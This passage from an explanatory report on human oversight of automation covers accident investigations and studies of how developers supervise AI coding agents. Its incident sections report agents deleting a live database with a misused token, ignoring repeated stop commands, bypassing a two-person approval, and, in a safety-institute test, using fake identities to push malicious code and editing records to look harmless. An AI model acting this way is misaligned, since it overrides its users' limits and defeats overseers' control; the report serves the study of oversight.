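Being told the right answer afterwards may help people for longer than seeing a single alarming failure. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that only ten gave any participants this kind of feedback. Typical participants had one session and no practice. People working with AI tended to do better than either people or AI alone when they got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but did worse when they got explanations without feedback.

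This is a serious objection to pessimistic conclusions from short experiments, because overseers might improve as they learn where a system goes wrong. However, the comparison is across studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result. Overseers of coding agents would also have trouble getting such feedback. A developer who approves a silent defect may not hear about it for months, if ever, and until then the agent's work looks like another success.

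## Accident investigations of fast and poorly understood automation

Accident investigators study overseers whose mistakes killed people or lost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas people in experiments usually know that a missed fault will hurt nobody. Investigators can often use logs to reconstruct events to a fraction of a second, then work out whether the overseer ran out of time, could not recognise the fault or failed for some other reason.

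### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's software and employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The last six seconds went as follows, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

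| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend and enters a straight stretch of road | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for a second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
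| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software never classed the woman as a pedestrian. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it did predict a collision, it delayed braking for a second. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it built in this delay and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the car gave no warning when the delay began. By the time the alarm sounded, the woman was less than four metres away.

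The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking. That is little time, since drivers in the take-over experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average. But the car did not have to stop completely to avoid her. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its original emergency brakes would have responded. In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car gave the woman time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a test-track reconstruction in Britain also found that these brakes would prevent the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed. Uber had disabled these brakes whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each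 other.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She had completed the route 73 times before. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

Inattention explains the operator's failure better than speed or opacity does, because she did not need to understand the software to recognise a person in the road, and she would probably have had time to act if she had been watching. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which fits the experiments in which people monitor a reliable system while doing something else. Speed made the lapse fatal, because one five-second glance away used up all the time she had to act.

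### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

On the night of 22 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a crew operating Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base. The system was guarding troops in Kuwait against Iraqi missiles. Its computer showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. They were watching their screens, but had little to check the computer against.

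The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the missile crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its airmen did not know about. The missile crew then fired, killing both airmen.

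This crew were in the loop, since they launched the missile themselves, but they had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. However, waiting might have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had based them on weapons from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition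 aircraft used.

In the same campaign, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both incidents and described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

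With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Over two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false targets. Training had not prepared the crews for this, because it had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms.

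The Board recommended giving operators more control over what the system does, but this can help only if they also have an independent way to check it. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, described operators who saw false targets on their screens and wondered whether they were real. With more time, the crew that fired on the Tornado might have found out whether its target was real, so the system's opacity and speed made each other's effects worse. The Board also cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes.

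### Why Petrov could reject a false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, also saw incoming missiles on his screen shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov had several advantages over the Patriot crew. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He could compare the satellites' warning with ground radar, which had detected no missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and had reasons to doubt it. He had minutes to think rather than seconds.

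Petrov's position also mattered, because his job was to report what he believed was happening, and other people would have decided whether to retaliate. If radar had picked up missiles a few minutes later, those people might still have been able to act. The Patriot crew had to decide alone whether to fire, and they believed the missile was coming for them.

Even so, Petrov was unsure, and he later put the chances that the alarm was real at about 50 percent. An organisation that wanted to rely on such judgement would have to give its overseers a second source of evidence and time to consult it, and accept that they would sometimes guess wrong.

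### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Staff at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had far more time than the Patriot crew and could have disconnected their system from the market, but they misunderstood what was wrong with it. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the program that sent Knight's orders to stock exchanges lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight agreed to the order as a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

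The fault came from code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. This code split each customer's order into smaller ones. For an order of 1,000 shares, for example, it might send several orders for 100 shares and stop when a counter showed that it had bought all 1,000. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

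In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a marker that had once activated the old code. When orders carrying the marker reached the missed server, they set off the old code, which kept buying or selling without stopping.

From about 8.01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

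Senior staff immediately noticed a large position building up, but it was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display each account's limits. It also fell behind during heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures.

While the program was still trading, staff tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This exposed the old code on those servers too, so orders carrying the marker now set off the fault on all eight. If the servers shared these orders equally, the attempted repair increased the number of affected orders eightfold. Staff had undone the latest change, which is often a sensible response to a sudden software fault.

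Opacity was therefore the decisive problem, and speed made it expensive, with losses averaging about $10 million a minute. Staff could still have limited the damage without understanding the fault, by disconnecting the program first and investigating afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to do this. The decision would not have been easy, since Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting would have interrupted service to its customers.

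An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second.

### A five-second pause in the flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic limit interrupted a fast failure. The failure began in the market for E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. At 2.32 p.m., a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 of them. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

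High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed these sales for the first nine minutes. They then sold heavily for three minutes and passed contracts back and forth among themselves for another minute and a half. This trading raised the volume, and the fund manager's program responded by selling faster. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, for example, the program would increase its sales from 1,800 a minute to 9,000, even if no new buyers had arrived. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints US regulators' lessons from the crash, including their warning that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market has enough buyers and sellers.

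The sales drove the index down about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover.

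The fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, so it sold more than half of its order after the pause, while the market was rising. This suggests that the order's size did not cause the crash by itself, and that the market could absorb the order once other traders had returned. CME made a similar point in a statement that Misunderstood Finance (2010) also reprints, objecting that the order was only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running.

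CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel their orders. The exchange had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but figures from the futures regulator's staff are consistent with its account. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting* reports that the gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers asked, which had widened during the crash, quickly returned to normal after the pause. Nobody can be sure how much the pause contributed, because there was only one such event and prices might have fallen far enough to attract buyers without it.

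The pause also lasted only five seconds, so few traders can have used it to investigate what was happening. Programs could use it to reassess prices, and people who were already watching might have changed an order. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if major news moved the market. Regulators and exchanges have since changed their rules for halting markets.

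The pause did not protect other markets. A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2.45, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as clearly erroneous.

A trader at the fund had 13 minutes to stop the selling program before the pause. But the program was following its instructions, and the danger came from its interaction with other firms' programs, which the trader could not see. This is close to what Perrow feared from systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions. By the time falling prices made the problem obvious, people had only a few minutes to diagnose it and agree on a response. The exchange's safeguard did not require a diagnosis or an agreement, because CME had decided in advance when trading should stop.

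### The 737 MAX and "immediate" action

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a fault in its 737 MAX airliner and assumed they would do so immediately. Two of these aircraft crashed soon after take-off, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people.

Both accidents involved MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. A false reading from one sensor could set it off. Pilots could counter each movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. They could also use a separate pair of switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

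On the Lion Air flight, the first nose-down movement lasted ten seconds. The pilots countered it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. After a break of nearly two minutes while the wing flaps were out, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered all of these movements, though the last few only partly. They had the strength and skill to respond but never shut MCAS off.

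The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed in its design that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and follow memorised procedures. This was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers. In practice, pilots had to act within seconds, because MCAS could move the tail for about ten seconds at a time and then start again.

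Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would move it. But the simulation left out the false sensor reading and the warnings it triggered. In the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses.

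The pilots also had no explanation connecting these signs. According to the magazine Flying, Boeing omitted specific training on MCAS because it expected an MCAS fault to look like runaway trim, a familiar problem in which the tail keeps moving by itself. Runaway trim is continuous, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilots countered it and started again a few seconds later.

Because Boeing expected pilots to act in time, it rated an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating determined the safety requirements that the system had to meet. The aircraft's safety case therefore relied on human oversight, but nobody had measured how reliable that oversight was under realistic conditions. The FAA and the industry had acknowledged in a joint study as early as 2002 that they had no satisfactory way to assess the chance of human error in such cases.

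After the first crash, the FAA told airlines what a false sensor reading could do and instructed pilots to cut power to the tail motor and leave it off. Knowing this did not save the Ethiopian pilots once the fault had progressed too far. They discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS movement and appear to have used them, but by then the tail was out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The flight data suggest that they restored power about 32 seconds before impact. They moved the tail briefly in the right direction, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

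### What accident reports leave out

A different Lion Air crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier. They countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the tail was moving by itself. The captain cut power to the motor, switched it back on to see whether the problem had gone, and switched it off for good when the problem returned. The crew then adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

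We know about this success mainly because the next flight crashed. Accident reports can show how oversight fails, but not how often. Suppose overseers face 1,000 dangerous faults and handle 990 of them safely. Investigators study the other ten, so someone who reads only their reports will see overseers fail every time. If the overseers had handled only 500 of them safely, there would be more reports, but they would describe much the same thing.

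Companies could keep records that count successful interventions as well as failures. Uber's test cars, for example, had a tablet on which operators marked whether they had taken over because of a potentially dangerous situation, though a count of these cases would need some check on whether the danger was real. The previous Lion Air crew told an engineer about the speed, altitude and control warnings when they landed, yet the aircraft took off again with the same fault. A successful intervention may therefore leave the danger in place for the next overseer, especially if nobody asks what made it necessary.

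Hindsight also makes faults look easier to recognise than they were. Knight's 97 emails seem an obvious warning to anyone who knows that the old code caused the loss, but staff who usually ignored such messages saw no reason to read these. To judge whether they should have noticed, an investigator would need to know how many similar emails had turned out to be harmless. Similarly, a table of the last six seconds before the Uber crash draws the reader's attention to the woman in the road, but nothing in the car alerted the operator to her.

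Investigators can correct for some of this by reconstructing what people knew at each moment, but they still have to estimate what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react rests on braking tests and assumptions about where drivers look as they leave a bend. These are reasonable but less certain than the car's recorded speed.

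An investigation can end too early if it settles on "human error". In the Uber case, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. If Uber had only replaced the operator, the next one would have worked alone with the same software and with Volvo's emergency brakes still disabled. Instead, the company put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency brakes active. It also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to stop discarding an object's past positions.

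Despite the design faults, the operator bears some responsibility for choosing to watch television. But an overseer can follow every rule and still cause a disaster. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Disciplining them would not have fixed the broad missile criteria, the missing communications equipment or the training to fire early.

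## Usage logs, incident records and interviews about AI coding agents

Accident investigations concentrate on serious failures, while usage logs also cover ordinary work, when developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and usually nothing goes wrong. The logs show what people clicked, but seldom what they read or understood. Surveys and interviews provide some of that information, and public incident databases add cases in which supervision failed.

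### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every command that needs their permission. Anthropic put the share at 93% when it introduced its automated check, and it had reached 97% by August 2026. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that about half of command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything the user could do.

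A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an overseer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9% of prompts. Users refuse 3%, about 30 times as many, presumably because they often dislike a command for some other reason. When a command is harmless, the log looks the same whether or not the user read the command before approving it. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

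When Claude Code proposes a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible, since plans come up less often and describe the work in terms closer to what the user asked for. But attention probably explains only part of the gap, because plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, whereas few people have a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

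### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of millions of interactions to study how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had completed around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent stops or the user interrupts it.)

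Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users move from in the loop to on the loop, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, they direct their attention better, because a developer who ignores hundreds of harmless commands has more attention left for when the agent misunderstands the task.

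The same figures are also consistent with attention lapsing as people come to trust the agent. The technology news site The Decoder observed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Some of the additional interruptions may also replace refusals. A beginner who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt.

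The comparison also involves different people. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so users who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start than others to let an agent run.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Only 21% often did so when the agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files, compared with 36% when it asked to use the internet or a connected tool. Developers therefore take more care over some dangers than others.

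But developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If they had only shifted their attention to where it mattered most, one would expect them to review actions more closely or use more safeguards. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

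Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. Most of this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general, though people seldom exaggerate their carelessness in a survey.

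People also appear to supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. An AI model classified the actions and could not see every safeguard, but the pattern is what we would expect from the queueing model, since a complex task has more steps to approve.

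### More code than people can read

Developers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the project. Agents have greatly increased the amount of code to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 25 to 50 hours to read each week's code. This is one person's account, but 69% of the developers in the survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. The problem is also spreading. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with some agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

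Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that public projects on GitHub merge agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discuss them less, even per line changed. In 40.1% of cases, the only person to examine an agent's change was the developer who had assigned it the work. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

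Researchers disagree about whether human review of agents' code is getting better or worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human work. They also cite a study that found individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both could be true if more projects require review while each reviewer puts less effort into it. Some results also depend on definitions, since agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

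Defects are harder to count than reviews. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked merged changes for 30 days to see whether a later change repaired them. In popular projects in the first half of 2025, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes and 2.34% of 4,063 human changes were repaired. When changes were compared within the same project, the odds of repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

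More than 96% of the agents' changes needed no known repair within a month, and today's agents are much more capable than those of early 2025. But the study could count only defects that somebody found and fixed, so a change with a defect that nobody discovered within 30 days would count as a success. The count could also be biased against the agents if teams look harder for faults in code they know an agent wrote.

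A reviewer would have had trouble spotting the faulty changes before merging, because agent changes that later needed a repair looked almost identical to those that did not on the measures the researchers checked. The only useful sign was the number of commits, or saved steps, in a change. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a repair. This fits the view that reviewers should worry about sprawling changes, though the retry example shows that a small change can be dangerous too.

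Review stops or improves much of agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but that people revised nearly half of these first. Some of those revisions must have been stylistic. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), agents' pull requests are accepted less often than people's in the same popular projects, and reviewers close most of the rejected ones without commenting on any particular line.

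*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) compared about 33,600 agent pull requests with 6,600 human ones. Pull requests with more review activity were more likely to be merged if a human wrote them, but less likely if an agent did. Perhaps reviewers discuss a colleague's change to improve it, but discuss an agent's change mainly when something is wrong.

### Plans and passing tests as proof

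For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents in their jobs. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with it, gave it small tasks and checked the results.

Some developers checked the agent's work thoroughly. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others in the interviews took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and reviewed the plan instead of the code. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. Others skimmed the changes for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent when the subject was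 unfamiliar. One read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that the lines all "looked legit", and released it.

These shortcuts work in ordinary cases, which is probably why people keep using them. Reading a plan takes a few minutes, and code that follows a sensible plan and passes its tests is usually fine. But tests prove little about the cases they leave out, as the three layers of retries showed, and reading a plan can't reveal a mistake the agent makes later.

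A fuller record often contains evidence of an error before the run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents on test tasks. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run but became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A person watching might have caught some of these errors in time, but would have had to recognise the one relevant line in the log. The developers in the interviews seldom looked at such logs, and only skimmed them when they did.

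Noticing a mistake during a run did not always help either. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so stopping it, rewriting the instructions and starting again worked better. Starting again only wastes time if the work so far has done no harm, but it does not undo changes the agent has already made outside the project.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, because nobody can read everything that several agents produce. Developers also know what they are risking. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven users nevertheless preferred to check in only at key milestones. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks.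 People who give agents longer tasks may need to watch them more closely, or may find watching them even harder.

### What went wrong in 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied what happens when supervision breaks down. They took 695 incidents from two public databases, which rely mainly on press reports, and recorded how much autonomy the system had at the time. Autonomy was low if a person took part in each of the system's contributions and high if the system led the work by itself between occasional contacts with a person. Three of their 12 kinds of failure bear directly on real-time oversight:

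| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| A failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| All incidents in the study | 453 | 242 | 695 |

The second row is largely a problem of time, and accounts for 22% of the high-autonomy incidents but only about 1% of the others. The first row is closer to a problem of understanding, and accounts for 16% of the high-autonomy incidents and 25% of the rest. This is consistent with the idea that putting a person into each step gives them time to act but doesn't help them recognise an error.

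The pattern is suggestive at best. The time result follows partly from the definitions, because someone who takes part in every step will usually have a chance to object. The incidents also include chatbots, voice assistants and other systems unrelated to coding. One of the undetected errors was a set of invented references in a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government with the help of AI. An outside academic spotted them after publication.

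Another case was a silent software defect. An agent belonging to Lovable, a service that builds websites from written requests, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked permitted users and let strangers in. The publishing process didn't catch the mistake, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One exposed 18,697 users' records. Testing the check once as a permitted user and once as a stranger should have revealed the problem, but someone had to think of running that test.

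### A database, an inbox and an outage

The nine-second deletion mentioned earlier happened at the company PocketOS. A coding agent in Cursor, a popular program for writing software, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It found an access token for the company's hosting service, Railway, and used it to delete the live database and every backup stored on the same volumes. The company had obtained the token for managing internet domains, and nothing indicated that the token could also be used to delete live data.

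An alert developer might be able to read a command and stop it in nine seconds, but only if they knew it was dangerous. Anyone who thought the token could only manage domains would have seen little reason to hurry. An approval prompt would have removed the time limit but not the misunderstanding. The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", which got a lot of attention, but such a statement is poor evidence of why the agent did it.

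In the second case, the overseer understood what was going wrong. A director of AI alignment at Meta, whose job was to make AI systems do what people intend, saw an agent built with OpenClaw start deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she got to her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

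She noticed the fault, understood it and decided what to do while most of the harm was still avoidable. But she lacked causal power, because her stop command was only another message to the agent, which could fail to follow it like any other instruction. Almost all of the delay came between her sending the command and its taking effect. An organisation would miss this kind of failure if it tested whether its staff could recognise a fault but never tested the stop button.

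The third case shows how an agent can get past an approval step. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, assigned the company's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally required approval from two people, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass that requirement. It deleted the environment it was working on to recreate it, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, this was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review rules only afterwards.

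Amazon has disputed accounts that blame AI for the outage, attributing it to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. On either account, the agent had wider permissions than it should have had. The company had designed its process to keep a human in the loop, but nobody with the authority to refuse the deletion considered it before it went ahead.

### A malicious change that a reviewer refused

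Human review succeeded in a more alarming case in July 2026. *Incident Report* describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

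In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

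The request needed the maintainer's approval, so the maintainer could safely hesitate. It also came from strangers, which gives a reviewer a reason for suspicion that developers seldom have about their own agents. Most of the developers in the studies above were reviewing work they had asked for and wanted to use.

The institute's own staff, who were on the loop, did much less well than the reviewer who stopped an attack. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody at the institute noticed until the morning of 28 July, when a security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that its general monitoring found the problem only after the fact.

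Maintainers cannot be relied on to catch such attacks. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A more skilful agent could try the same attack on thousands of projects and would need only one maintainer to accept. If each maintainer independently refused 99% of malicious changes, an agent that approached 100 projects would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

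### How often does supervision fail?

Like accident reports, these records are not enough to calculate how often supervision fails. That would require knowing how many times agents acted under similar conditions without trouble. Anthropic comes closest to providing that number. It judged that 0.8% of the nearly one million actions it sampled were irreversible, or about 8,000, but it does not report how many of those were mistakes.

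The databases also miss many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. If the databases collected incidents independently, this would suggest a total of about 53 incidents (20 × 16 / 6), of which the two databases together contained 30. The real total is probably higher, because a well-publicised incident is more likely to appear in both. Neither database can include a failure that a company kept to itself or that nobody noticed.

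Even when an incident gets into a database, the entry often omits the information most important for judging oversight. Neither database has a field for how autonomous the system was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to pass an approval step or whether anyone could undo the result. Wang and colleagues had to work out the level of autonomy from news reports and could sort it only into low and high. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer systems and changes in what journalists cover.

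Companies' own logs can include near misses. Anthropic's internal record of agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that a user told to "cancel my job". It searched for jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job might have belonged to somebody else. But few developers seem to keep such records. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they logged or audited what their agents did.

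Review records can also understate how closely people check code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, but developers may have read some of that code closely and merged it without leaving a comment. In other cases, developers may have left an approving comment on code they had not read.

A company could estimate its own failure rate by having experts re-examine a random sample of the actions its staff approved. As with a model's track record, the sample would have to be large and the experts would have to recognise the danger, which is much easier for a deleted folder than a silent defect.

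## What safety standards and AI laws require of a human safeguard

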